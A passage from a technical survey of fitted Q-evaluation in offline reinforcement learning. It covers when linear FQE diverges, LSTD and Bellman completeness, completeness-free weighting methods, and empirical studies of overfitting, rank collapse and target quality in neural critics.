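$$\Sigma_{\text{cov}} = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{cr}} = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i'^\top, \qquad b = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i r_i.$$

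One Bellman iteration then replaces $\theta$ with $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}(b + \gamma\Sigma_{\text{cr}}\theta)$. Write $M = \gamma\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$. Starting from zero, $K$ iterations give

$$\theta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M^k\, \Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1} b.$$

For a table, $M$ is $\gamma$ times the matrix of estimated transition probabilities. In the example above, it is 1.8. $M$ doesn't depend on the rewards, so an analyst using linear features can compute it before running any iterations.

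If the true Q-function is $\phi^\top\theta^*$, the error also has an exact formula, which Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derive in a version with a ridge penalty. Without the penalty it reads

$$\theta_K - \theta^* = M^K(\theta_0 - \theta^*) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M^k e,$$

where $e$ is the error that a single regression would make if its targets came from the true Q-function. It reflects chance in the recorded rewards and next states. The first term is the truncation error, and the second is the same noise entering again at every iteration.

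Whether the error grows with further iterations depends on the eigenvalues of $M$, the factors by which it stretches particular directions. If all of them have magnitude below 1, the first term vanishes and the second levels off, as it does in the tabular case. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* that if an eigenvalue $\lambda$ has magnitude above 1, the variance grows at least in proportion to $|(\lambda^K-1)/(\lambda-1)|^2$. Their proof assumes the algorithm knows $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$ exactly, so noise in the rewards is enough to cause this growth.

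An unstable run can appear to converge at first. For example, two directions might have eigenvalues 0.9 and 1.2 and true coefficients 10 and 0, respectively. In this example, $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the second direction only.

| Iterations $K$ | Squared bias, first direction | Variance, second direction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 0.07 | 12.2 |
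| 18 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 140 | 140 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 5,393 | 5,393 |

The error is smallest after 18 iterations, and by 30 it is larger than that of the starting guess of zero. A hundred times as many records would cut the standard deviation to 0.001 but delay the growth of the variance by only about 13 iterations.

Eigenvalues below 1 guarantee convergence, but they don't guarantee small errors. For example, let

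$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but a starting error of 0.01 in the second coefficient produces an error in the first that climbs to 0.19 after about ten iterations before it fades. An error that rises over the first few iterations therefore does not prove divergence. Noise does more damage because it enters at every iteration, so an $e$ of 0.01 in the second coefficient eventually shifts the first by 5.

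Perdomo and colleagues capture this effect with a matrix that sums the squared powers of $M$, after rescaling the features so that $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ is the identity. Their error bound for FQE depends on the size of this matrix and doesn't contain $1/(1-\gamma)$ explicitly. The matrix's size can differ greatly from $1/(1-\gamma)$. In one of their examples, a state repeats with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to a state with no further reward. Each iteration multiplies the error by $p\gamma$, so with $p = 0.7$ errors shrink quickly however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

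### Solving for the fixed point directly

When FQE with linear features converges, its limit solves $\theta = \Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}b + M\theta$. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) solves this equation in one step, with $\theta = (\Sigma_{\text{cov}} - \gamma\Sigma_{\text{cr}})^{-1}b$. In the single-transition example the equation is $\theta = 1.8\,\theta$, whose only solution is the correct value of 0. If the recorded reward had been 0.01 by chance, LSTD would have returned −0.0125, while FQE would have reached about 1,594 after 20 iterations.

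LSTD never raises $M$ to a power, so a large eigenvalue does not harm the estimate. It needs only a unique solution, which exists as long as no eigenvalue equals exactly 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this condition is strictly weaker than the one for FQE, and that it is necessary for any method that relies only on averages such as $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$, $\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$ and $b$. When an eigenvalue equals 1, a second problem exists with the same averages but a different Q-function, so the method must be wrong about at least one of the two, even with unlimited data.

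A slightly larger version of the example shows where both methods fail. Let the state with $\phi = 2$ lead back to itself, and let a share $p$ of the records start in the state with $\phi = 1$ and the rest in the state with $\phi = 2$. The multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{4-2p}{4-3p}.$$

Each iteration multiplies the error by 0.9 when all records start in the second state, by 1 when a third start in the first, by 1.08 when half do, and by 1.52 when nine tenths do. FQE therefore converges only if fewer than a third of the records start in the first state. Perdomo and colleagues use the nine-tenths case to separate the two methods. The factor doesn't depend on the number of records, so FQE diverges even with a million records if they are split evenly between the two states.

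LSTD does poorly only near one third. At 34%, the multiplier is 1.0027 and LSTD magnifies the regression noise about 370 times. A hundred iterations of FQE magnify the same noise about 115 times, so stopping FQE early can give less variance than the exact LSTD solution, even where FQE would eventually diverge.

### Bellman completeness

The true Q-function is zero in both examples, so the class of multiples of $\phi$ contains it, a property called realisability. But FQE also has to fit the targets it computes from inaccurate intermediate estimates.

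Bellman completeness removes this problem by requiring the class to contain the expected targets of all its functions. The two-state example violates it. When $\theta = 1$, the states have values of 1 and 2, and the expected target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for both. No multiple of $\phi$ gives the two states the same nonzero value, so the regression can't match both targets, and its fit depends on each state's share of the records. If most records start in the first state, the fitted value is near 1.8 for that state and near 3.6 for the second, twice its target.

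Under completeness, each regression returns the exact Bellman update given enough data. Perdomo and colleagues show that every eigenvalue of $M$ then has magnitude at most $\gamma$.

In the two-state problem, the class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding all multiples of $\phi$ makes it incomplete, and then adding every other function on the two states makes it complete again.

Low distribution shift also makes FQE stable, even without completeness. All eigenvalues are below 1 if, in every direction in feature space, the ratio of the average squared size of the next-step features to that of the recorded features is below $1/\gamma^2$. This limit is 1.23 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 1.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so in long-horizon problems the ratio can barely exceed 1. Data from the target policy's own long-run distribution always meet the condition, because the ratio is then 1.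 The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state problem, it holds until 25% of the records start in the first state, while FQE is stable up to 33%.

### An early test with pre-trained features

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested whether features from trained neural networks would avoid these problems. They used six standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar and four simulated walking or running robots. For each task, they trained a target policy online and used the last hidden layer of the value network from that training as features, so the true Q-function should have been close to linear in those features.

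Every dataset combined one million transitions from the target policy with either half a million to two million transitions from random behaviour or one million from one of four weaker policies. The ridge penalty was chosen with hindsight as whichever of five values gave the smallest final error.

FQE was accurate with the target policy's data alone. Adding random transitions generally raised the error, and adding more raised it further. With data from weaker policies, the error in some cases grew exponentially with the number of iterations. The final root mean squared error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. For comparison, the average value of a state was about 90 on CartPole, 320 on the Hopper robot and 340 on the Walker robot. Only five combinations had an error smaller than the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one.

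A worse added policy didn't always produce a larger error. On CartPole, data from the second-best of the four weaker policies pushed the error above 1,000, but data from the two worst gave errors of only 9 and 15. Either an eigenvalue that happens to cross 1 or a single diverging run among the five behind each figure would produce this pattern.

Adding two million random transitions also increased LSTD's error, though less dramatically, from 2.2 to 16.9 on Hopper and from 13.9 to 67.8 on Walker. Since LSTD doesn't iterate, repeated Bellman updates can't be the only cause of these increases.

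Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation that isolates another cause of error growth, too few transitions. It used 100 features, 100 or 200 transitions, and rewards chosen so that the true parameters satisfied the Bellman equation exactly on every transition. The error still grew exponentially over 100 iterations, though much more slowly with 200 transitions. They drew the current and next feature vectors independently with mean zero, so with unlimited data $\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$ would be zero and FQE would converge almost at once. More data would therefore have removed this instability, but not the one in the two-state problem.

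Both experiments kept the features frozen, so they provide little evidence about networks that keep training during FQE. The features of those networks change during the run, so no single matrix $M$ describes all of it. The features can also lose representation rank, meaning that they come to span fewer independent directions.

### What completeness guarantees

Under completeness, error grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) gives the sharpest rates here. It studies tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, and therefore exactly $H$ regressions. The analysis uses data from $n$ complete episodes and assumes that the behaviour policy visits every part of the state-action space with a density bounded away from zero.

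For a fixed set of features, they prove that the error in the policy's value is of order

$$\frac{H^{1.5}}{\sqrt n}$$

plus a term of order $H^3/n$, up to logarithms. Earlier analyses had $H^2/\sqrt n$. In the leading term, doubling the horizon therefore requires 8 times as many episodes for the same accuracy, compared with 16 times under the older bound. If the features can also represent the probability ratio, which is how much more often the target policy reaches a pair at a given step than the behaviour policy does, the leading term improves to $H/\sqrt n$. That matches the best known result for tables, and the requirement falls to 4 times as many episodes. FQE doesn't have to estimate the ratio to benefit from this.

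Similar rates provably hold when the number of features grows with the dataset, as long as the Q-functions are smooth enough. The value estimate can then converge at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ even though the estimated Q-function converges more slowly, because errors at individual states partly cancel in the average.

Without the assumption on probability ratios, reaching the $n^{-1/2}$ rate requires more features than ordinary regression does. At one level of smoothness, the number of features should grow roughly like $n^{1/3}$ instead of $n^{1/5}$. Each regression then overfits as judged by its own prediction error, but the extra features reduce the bias, and averaging removes much of the added variance. An analyst who tunes every regression for its own prediction error may therefore choose a model that is too simple for estimating the policy's value. If the probability ratio is as smooth as the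 Q-function, the usual number of features is enough.

Wang and colleagues call completeness a mild condition in this setting, because a sufficiently smooth transition probability turns any bounded function of the next state into a smooth function of the current one. That argument applies to very broad classes of smooth functions, but completeness remains a demanding condition for an analyst with a few dozen fixed features.

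### Doing without completeness

Three results from 2025 and 2026 replace completeness with other assumptions. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) keeps FQE and changes only how much each record counts. It attributes the instability to a mismatch between two ways of averaging errors. Each regression minimises the average error over the dataset. A Bellman update always shrinks the largest error and the average error over the state-action pairs that the target policy visits, but it can increase the average error over the dataset.

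They therefore weight each record by its pair's share of the target policy's discounted visits, divided by that pair's share of the dataset. They discount these visits by a separate factor $\beta$, between $\gamma^2$ and 1. With exact weights and unlimited data, each iteration then multiplies the error by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 and equals $\sqrt\gamma$ when $\beta = \gamma$. The method converges even if the class doesn't contain the true Q-function, and the final error is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times that of the best approximation in the class.

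In the two-state problem with 90% of the records starting in the first state, these weights lower the multiplier from 1.52 to 0.92. Records from the first state get a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 9.1. Such uneven weights increase variance because they reduce the effective sample size to about 12% of the actual size. In the original example, no record starts at $\phi = 2$, so the weight would be infinite and the method cannot help.

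Van der Laan and Kallus confirmed the stabilising effect with exact weights on small problems where ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged. They then tested estimated weights on a version of CartPole, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each and a discount factor of 0.98. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 (14%) and helped in 44 of the 50 datasets. The gain was consistent but modest, and the shift was mild enough that the weighted data kept about 76% of their effective size. The theory also requires a convex function class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

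The weights must also be estimated, and earlier methods generally needed their own completeness-like conditions to do this. To avoid these conditions, van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, propose an iterative procedure that resembles FQE but runs forward in time. Each iteration takes the current weights, moves the weighted records one step ahead under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution, and fits new weights to the result.

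The fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Moving distributions forward shrinks this divergence by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and fitting with the same divergence preserves this reduction as long as the class contains the true weights. With unlimited data, another iteration therefore cannot amplify the error. On finite data, the error bound has a term that shrinks with further iterations and a statistical term that doesn't grow with them. The analyst can use the final weights in FQE or use them to average the recorded rewards, which requires no Q-function.

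The assumptions are now about the weights. The class must contain the weights or come close, their logarithms must be bounded and form a convex set, and the target policy must have some chance of reaching every pair in the data. The dataset must also cover what the target policy does. When it doesn't, a variant counts only the visits before the first uncovered pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, but the bound may be useless, as it would be for the machine whose records contain no hour of running, where it would be zero.

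Even with good coverage and linear features that can represent the Q-function of every policy, the number of separate transitions needed for accurate evaluation can grow with the number of states, as Foster and colleagues proved in 2022. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) shows that complete trajectories remove this dependence on the number of states, provided that the analyst also knows the behaviour policy.

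The argument starts with a case where completeness fails. Suppose one action in a state earns 1 immediately, while another earns 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both are worth 1 under every policy, so a single feature can represent both values. But if the current estimate for the next state is zero, the targets are 1 and 0.5, and the same feature cannot fit both. This happens in states where the choice of action makes little difference to the total reward. The method therefore skips these states by adding up the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice matters, and it uses an estimated value only there. Completeness holds again if the right states are skipped. The sums require consecutive records, so separate transitions are not enough.

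The required number of trajectories is of order $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures coverage, $H$ is the horizon, $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This is polynomial, but doubling the horizon multiplies it by 128. The data must also cover every policy, not just the target policy. The learner doesn't know in advance which states to skip, so it has to consider many possible choices. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient implementation of their closely related method for finding a good policy.

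## Does a neural Q-function overfit when it is trained longer on the same data?

A neural critic often gets worse when it is trained for more gradient steps on the same data, but experiments point to different causes. The critic may memorise chance patterns in the data, which is overfitting in the usual sense. Its features may lose representation rank, so it can no longer fit its targets. Or the targets may be so poor that fitting them more closely makes the critic's estimates worse. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, which changes the policy during training and often collects new data, so this evidence applies to FQE only indirectly.

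### A controlled study with known true values

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used eight problems small enough to compute the true Q-function exactly. These were four grid worlds, a chain of states in which one of the two actions leads back to the start, simplified versions of two standard control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley), and a random graph of 256 states. The critics were networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each.

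They ran three variants of fitted Q-iteration, each with one more source of error than the last. The exact variant updates every state-action pair using the known transition probabilities, so it has no sampling error. The sampled variant replaces those probabilities with new transitions sampled for each Bellman iteration. The replay variant collects new transitions in each iteration, adds them to a growing store called a replay buffer, and trains on samples from it. This variant is close to standard deep Q-learning.

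With the exact variant, small networks ended up much further from the true Q-function than the best approximation they could represent. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because this variant has none. Fu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small networks could not represent all the intermediate Q-functions, which is a failure of Bellman completeness. Larger networks mostly avoided this problem. Only 0.9% of the experiments with networks diverged.

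One experiment measured overfitting by saving the sequence of Q-functions from an ordinary training run, then repeating each regression with different amounts of data and computing the exact expected error of each fit. Because the sequence was fixed in advance, errors could not build up from one regression to the next. More data gave a lower error, as would be expected from ordinary overfitting. Sampling from the replay buffer gave the lowest error on the current policy's states and actions, even though much of the buffer came from older policies. In this test, the variety of the data mattered more than whether it came from the current policy.

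The experiment closest to "training longer" used the replay variant with 32 new transitions per iteration and varied the number of gradient steps per transition. An intermediate number of steps worked best. The algorithm learned slowly with too few steps, while with too many it could learn quickly at first but ended up with a worse policy.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues then tested how much a perfect stopping rule could help. They ran each regression to convergence, then kept the intermediate critic with either the lowest true Bellman error or the greedy policy with the highest return. These rules can't be used in practice because they require knowing the true errors or returns. Even so, they call the improvement "modest" in the results section, although they write of "huge benefits" in the conclusion. The results section is more reliable here because it describes the measured curves. A better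 rule may still exist, because the best critic for one regression isn't necessarily the best starting point for the next.

Large networks were still better despite overfitting, because the bias of small networks was more harmful. The recommendation was therefore to keep the network large and choose the number of gradient steps carefully.

They found the same decline in TD3, a widely used algorithm that trains a critic and a policy network together, on two simulated robots with a buffer of 20,000 transitions. Performance clearly fell as the number of gradient steps per transition rose. They attribute this to overfitting in the critic, but the policy network was also trained for the extra steps, so the experiment doesn't show which network was responsible.

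None of these experiments is pure FQE. In the gradient-step experiments, a worse critic produces a worse policy, which then collects different data. FQE keeps the policy and the data fixed, so a decline of the same size there would need another explanation. The regressions along a saved sequence apply best to FQE, but they show only that a network fits its targets less accurately when it has less data.

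### Memorised noise

If a critic memorises noise, extra gradient steps should lower its TD error on the training records and raise it on held-out records. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in soft actor-critic, which trains a critic and a policy together. They compared 1, 3, 9 and 20 gradient steps per new transition on simulated control tasks. More steps usually gave worse policies, most clearly on a task in which a fish swims to a target.

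Before looking at held-out error, they tried to rule out other causes of the decline in performance. An overtrained agent might collect worse data, so they recorded the data from one successful run and fed them in the same order to new agents, which had no influence on data collection. Performance still declined. It also declined when they shuffled the records to test whether the changing mix of data was to blame. As a sign of extrapolation to unfamiliar actions, they measured how much higher the critic rated the policy's actions than the recorded ones. This gap tracked the decline on some tasks, but on the fish task it hardly changed while performance fell.

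On the fish task, more gradient steps went with a higher validation TD error and a lower return. Up to 9 steps, the training TD error fell, which is consistent with memorisation. At 20 steps, the critic fitted its training data less well too, so something other than memorisation probably contributed.

Li and colleagues also tested how well each measure could be used to choose among the four settings. They ranked the settings by actual return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and recorded the average rank of the setting chosen using each measure. Random choice would average 2.5.

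| Measure used to choose | Average rank, fish task | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value given to the policy's own actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Average error against observed returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation TD error was clearly the best measure on the fish task, but over all seven tasks it led by only 0.09, and each figure had a standard error of about 0.05. The error against observed returns did poorly, perhaps because Li and colleagues estimated it from only ten trajectories and because positive and negative errors cancel in the average.

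Experiments that regularised the critic provide stronger evidence. Several regularisers, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, lowered the validation TD error, and those that lowered it most usually performed well. Li and colleagues also trained several agents with different regularisers on shared data and usually let the one with the lowest validation TD error act. Over 13 tasks, this approach ranked 3.15 on average among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed regulariser. On the fish task, choosing by training TD error instead consistently selected the agent that overfitted most.

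Even so, Li and colleagues write that validation TD error alone can't establish overfitting. In ordinary regression the held-out targets are fixed, but here they depend on the critic's own predictions and change as it trains. TD error also depends on the size of the rewards, so an agent that learns to collect more reward may have a larger error than one that has learned nothing.

A low TD error doesn't guarantee an accurate value either. If a critic puts the value of always running the machine at 9 instead of 10, its one-step target is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The TD error is 0.1, but the value is wrong by 1. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) gives the general relation for a chain of $H$ steps without discounting. The value error at the start is exactly the sum of the signed one-step errors from there to the end:

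$$\epsilon_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t.$$

If the one-step errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the typical value error over $H$ steps is $\sqrt{H}$ times the typical one-step error. With 1,000 steps and a one-step error of 0.1, the value error is about 3.2, but it is 100 if all the one-step errors have the same sign. Two critics with the same validation TD error can therefore differ by a factor of about 30 in their error on the value that FQE is meant to estimate.

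Unlike FQE, Li and colleagues' setup added the recorded data gradually, so the critic first trained on a small part of the data. With batches of 256 records drawn uniformly from the data received so far, a record present from step 10,000 is drawn about 1,200 times by step one million at one gradient step per transition, and about 24,000 times at 20. According to Li and colleagues, much of the damage occurs in this early stage, when high validation TD error leads to a worse final result. FQE has the whole dataset from the start, so this early damage should be smaller unless the whole dataset is small.

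### Loss of representation rank

A critic can also get worse because it loses the ability to fit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, which serve as features for a final linear layer. They recorded these features for a sample of state-action pairs in a matrix $\Phi$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, which measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

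$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}.$$

For example, singular values of 60, 39.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 2, because the third direction contributes almost nothing. A network with a low effective rank treats many different state-action pairs as nearly the same, even if it has many parameters.

Kumar and colleagues trained Q-learning critics on fixed datasets from Atari video games, simulated robots and a grid world. In all three settings, the effective rank of the critics' learned features fell after an initial period. On Atari, often only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature directions remained active by the end. In the grid world, the rank fell further with 200 gradient steps per Bellman iteration than with 10. Policy performance generally fell along with the rank.

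This decline looks different from memorisation. On the grid world, Kumar and colleagues found that the best linear combination of the features matched the true Q-function steadily less well once the rank had collapsed. On the Atari game Seaquest, the TD error rose as the rank fell, whereas a critic that was memorising its records would be expected to fit them increasingly well. The loss of rank also persisted on an Atari dataset four times as large, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the cause.

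In one of their experiments, the rank still dropped under FQE, where the target policy is fixed, so policy improvement isn't necessary for the effect. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on observed returns instead of targets computed from its own predictions. It did collapse when they reset the network before every regression, so the cause isn't simply that old parameters carry over. This is some of the most direct evidence about neural FQE, but it concerns the rank, and a falling rank doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate value estimate.

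A simplified model shows why repeated regression can lower the rank. Kumar and colleagues treat each regression as a fit with a penalty, which stands in for stopping gradient descent early, and write its effect as a matrix $A$ applied to the targets. Starting from zero, the estimate after $k$ iterations is

$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R, \qquad S = \gamma P^\pi A,$$

where $R$ is the vector of rewards and $P^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the target policy. Along a direction that $S$ multiplies by $s$, the sum in brackets equals $(1-s^k)/(1-s)$, the same expression as in the one-state problem. For $s = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, both factors are 1 after the first iteration. After ten they are 6.5 and 1.1, and in the limit they are 10 and 1.1. The stronger direction increasingly dominates, so the effective rank falls. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version under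 a technical condition on $S$.

Without a penalty, $A$ in the same formula is the identity matrix, and the sum converges to the exact solution of the Bellman equation, in which the stronger directions also dominate. Part of the fall in rank may therefore reflect the true values, which often vary mainly along a few slowly changing directions. The fall in rank becomes harmful when the network loses directions it needs.

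Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between rank and performance on a larger scale in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. They used fixed datasets from Atari, a set of small diagnostic tasks, and a three-dimensional navigation environment. Their Atari experiments included runs of 20 million gradient steps with 12 learning rates, and equally long runs with 128 variations in features such as the activation function, dataset size and loss.

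In a comparison limited to one algorithm and a few learning rates, as in earlier work, higher rank correlated with better performance at the end of training. When the comparison included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some runs with a collapsed rank performed as well as the best runs in the narrow comparison, while others kept a high rank and performed poorly.

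The results depended heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, so a unit can get stuck at zero and stop learning. The smoother tanh function doesn't have this problem. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on two Atari games, each for 2 million gradient steps, and compared the runs whose rank was above the median with the rest.

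| Game and activation function | Difference in normalised score, higher rank minus lower rank |
|---|---|
| Asterix, ReLU | 0.089 ± 0.025 |
| Asterix, tanh | 0.009 ± 0.005 |
| Gravitar, ReLU | 1.146 ± 0.163 |
| Gravitar, tanh | 0.185 ± 0.118 |

Rank and score were strongly associated in ReLU networks but only weakly in tanh networks. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced it by about 54, so these settings alone can change the rank a lot. The table doesn't establish causation, as Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge, because they sorted the runs by rank and could not set the rank directly. Units stuck at zero, for example, could lower both the rank and the score.

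Kumar and colleagues reported that a penalty designed to preserve rank improved offline results on Atari, but they did not claim that rank loss was the only problem, so the two studies are compatible. Rank loss can accompany failure in ReLU networks trained for a long time on fixed data, but a fall in rank alone does not show that the critic has become worse.

Gulcehre and colleagues also describe how this failure develops. In the first phase of training, the rank drops abruptly, sometimes to a single digit, without hurting performance. In the second, the rank rises again as the agent learns more complex behaviour. In the third, which doesn't always occur, the rank collapses again, and performance often collapses too. They saw all three phases in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but in Ice Hockey, where most of the data came from near-random play, the agent never left the first.

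The third phase appeared only in offline learning with bootstrapped targets (targets computed from the critic's own predictions), and only after long training. After 1 million gradient steps, the middle learning rates had the highest ranks. After 20 million, lower learning rates had the highest ranks because the runs with higher learning rates had already collapsed. A setting that looks safe at 1 million steps may therefore fail later.

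Gulcehre and colleagues call the third phase underfitting and found no evidence of the overfitting one would expect at this late stage in ordinary supervised learning. They suspect that the target network assigns wrong values to actions absent from the dataset and that these errors then spread. FQE has the same problem whenever the target policy takes such actions, though it doesn't maximize over its estimates as Q-learning does. The study's evidence is mainly game scores, which can stay the same while the estimated values become less accurate, so it doesn't rule out overfitting in a critic used for evaluation.

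They also varied the amount of data, from 5% of each Atari dataset to all of it. With 5%, both the rank and the score collapsed severely, and the agents never learned complex behaviour. More data generally helped, but the scores didn't follow the same order as the ranks. An agent trained on the full dataset could outperform one trained on half of it despite having a lower rank.

In the one-state problem, further fitting always reduces the bias, so only the variance can make the total error rise. But a network that loses rank during training can lose useful features and become less able to represent the Q-function, so its bias can rise too. An error curve that falls and then rises is therefore not enough to show that variance caused the rise.

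### Poor targets

A critic can fit its targets well and still get worse if the targets are wrong. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind and named it TD-overfitting. (The lead author is not the Fu of the 2019 study.) They trained variants of soft actor-critic on simulated robots using online learning, in which the agent keeps collecting data. Their networks were 256 to 4,096 units wide, and batch sizes ranged from 4 to 4,096.

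The batch size is the number of records averaged to compute one gradient step. A larger batch makes each step more precise, but it doesn't make training longer. On a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, larger batches lowered the training TD error at every network width. In networks with 256 or 512 units, they often left the validation TD error unchanged or raised it. In wider networks, this happened only with much larger batches.

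Fu, Rybkin and colleagues attribute the rise in held-out error to shared features rather than memorised training values. In their account, a small network has to use the same features for many different state-action pairs, so fitting some targets more precisely disturbs its values for other pairs, and those disturbances carry into the next targets. Memorisation could also make held-out error rise while training error falls, but it should be easiest for the largest networks, and here those networks had the lowest error on both sets.

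Fitting each target more closely also made the error grow faster in the linear example with features 1 and 2. That example is only an analogy for a neural network, because a network's features change during training, but it shows that fitting the targets too closely can do harm even when the data contain no noise.

To test the role of the targets, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues trained a second network, called a passive critic, alongside the main critic. The passive critic learned to predict the main critic's targets but did not influence those targets, the policy or the data. The researchers could therefore vary the size of the network that produced the targets separately from the size of the network that learned them.

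The size of the main critic, which produced the targets, mattered much more than the size of the passive critic, which learned them. When the main critic had width 512, even a passive critic of width 2,048 had a high validation error. It did only slightly better than smaller passive critics, and on the crawling task its error could rise during training. When the main critic had width 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 could match the targets quite well, and their validation error fell.

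The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the targets. The main critic also trains the policy that collects the data, so changing the critic's width changes the data too. The validation error measures how well the passive critic predicts the main critic's targets on new records, not how close either critic is to the true values. A small main critic might just produce erratic targets that are hard to predict. Still, memorisation in the passive critic alone doesn't easily explain the result, since a larger passive critic didn't do worse.

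In the 2019 experiments on small problems, too, only small networks benefited from following their targets less closely. Fu, Kumar and colleagues used exact updates without sampling error and slowed down the targets by moving them only part of the way to their new values in each iteration. This just delayed learning for most networks, but it slightly improved the final results for the two smallest, which had 4 and 16 units per layer.

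The number of gradient steps has a less direct effect in the 2025 study, where Fu, Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size shrinks as the number of gradient steps per transition grows. According to their fitted formula, going from 1 step to 8 reduces the best batch size by 46% on the crawling task and by 64% on the humanoid stand-up task. The exact batch size isn't critical, since batches 8 to 16 times larger than the predicted best increased the data needed to reach a given performance by about 30%.

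These results are weak evidence against memorisation on a fixed dataset. An online agent keeps receiving new transitions, so its memorisation of old ones matters less over time, but FQE never receives new ones. With a dataset of a few thousand records, a large network may have good targets and still have ample capacity to memorise noise, a case the online experiments don't cover.

### Evidence from fixed datasets

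There is clear evidence that policies can memorise fixed datasets. In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) trained several offline algorithms on datasets of 5,000 to 1 million transitions from an expert controlling simulated robots, for 1 million gradient steps on each dataset. At regular intervals, they compared the policy's actions with the expert's on the training data and on about 2 million held-out transitions.

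Policies trained on 5,000 transitions, about five episodes, matched the expert most closely on the training records and least closely on the held-out ones. For small datasets, the held-out error rose during training while the training error kept falling. The held-out error was lowest with 1 million transitions. TD3-BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, was usually the best algorithm with 1 million transitions and the worst with 5,000.

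This is the classical picture of overfitting, but the error here is the difference between two actions, and the target actions are recorded and never change. A critic has to predict long-run rewards using targets that it produces itself. Even for policies, a large held-out error doesn't always mean a bad policy. An imitation algorithm that could also practise in the simulator matched the expert's actions less well but earned higher scores.

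*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) comes closer to measuring a critic's accuracy on fixed data. It compares ordinary one-step Q-learning, whose targets contain one recorded reward, with a version whose targets add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate. The datasets cover the states and actions evenly, which largely removes distribution shift. The paper reports both versions' TD error and their error against the true optimal Q-function. One-step Q-learning had high errors against the true values, which the paper attributes to bias accumulating from one estimate to the next. The paper also examines whether different hyperparameters could prevent this and concludes that the accumulation may be a fundamental limitation.

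The comparison between the two versions supports that conclusion, which concerns a long chain of estimates. But the error against the true Q-function on one dataset includes both systematic error and the effects of chance in that dataset. The algorithm also optimizes the policy, so some of its error arises because taking the maximum tends to select overestimated actions. An FQE user therefore can't determine from these results how much of the error would disappear with more data.

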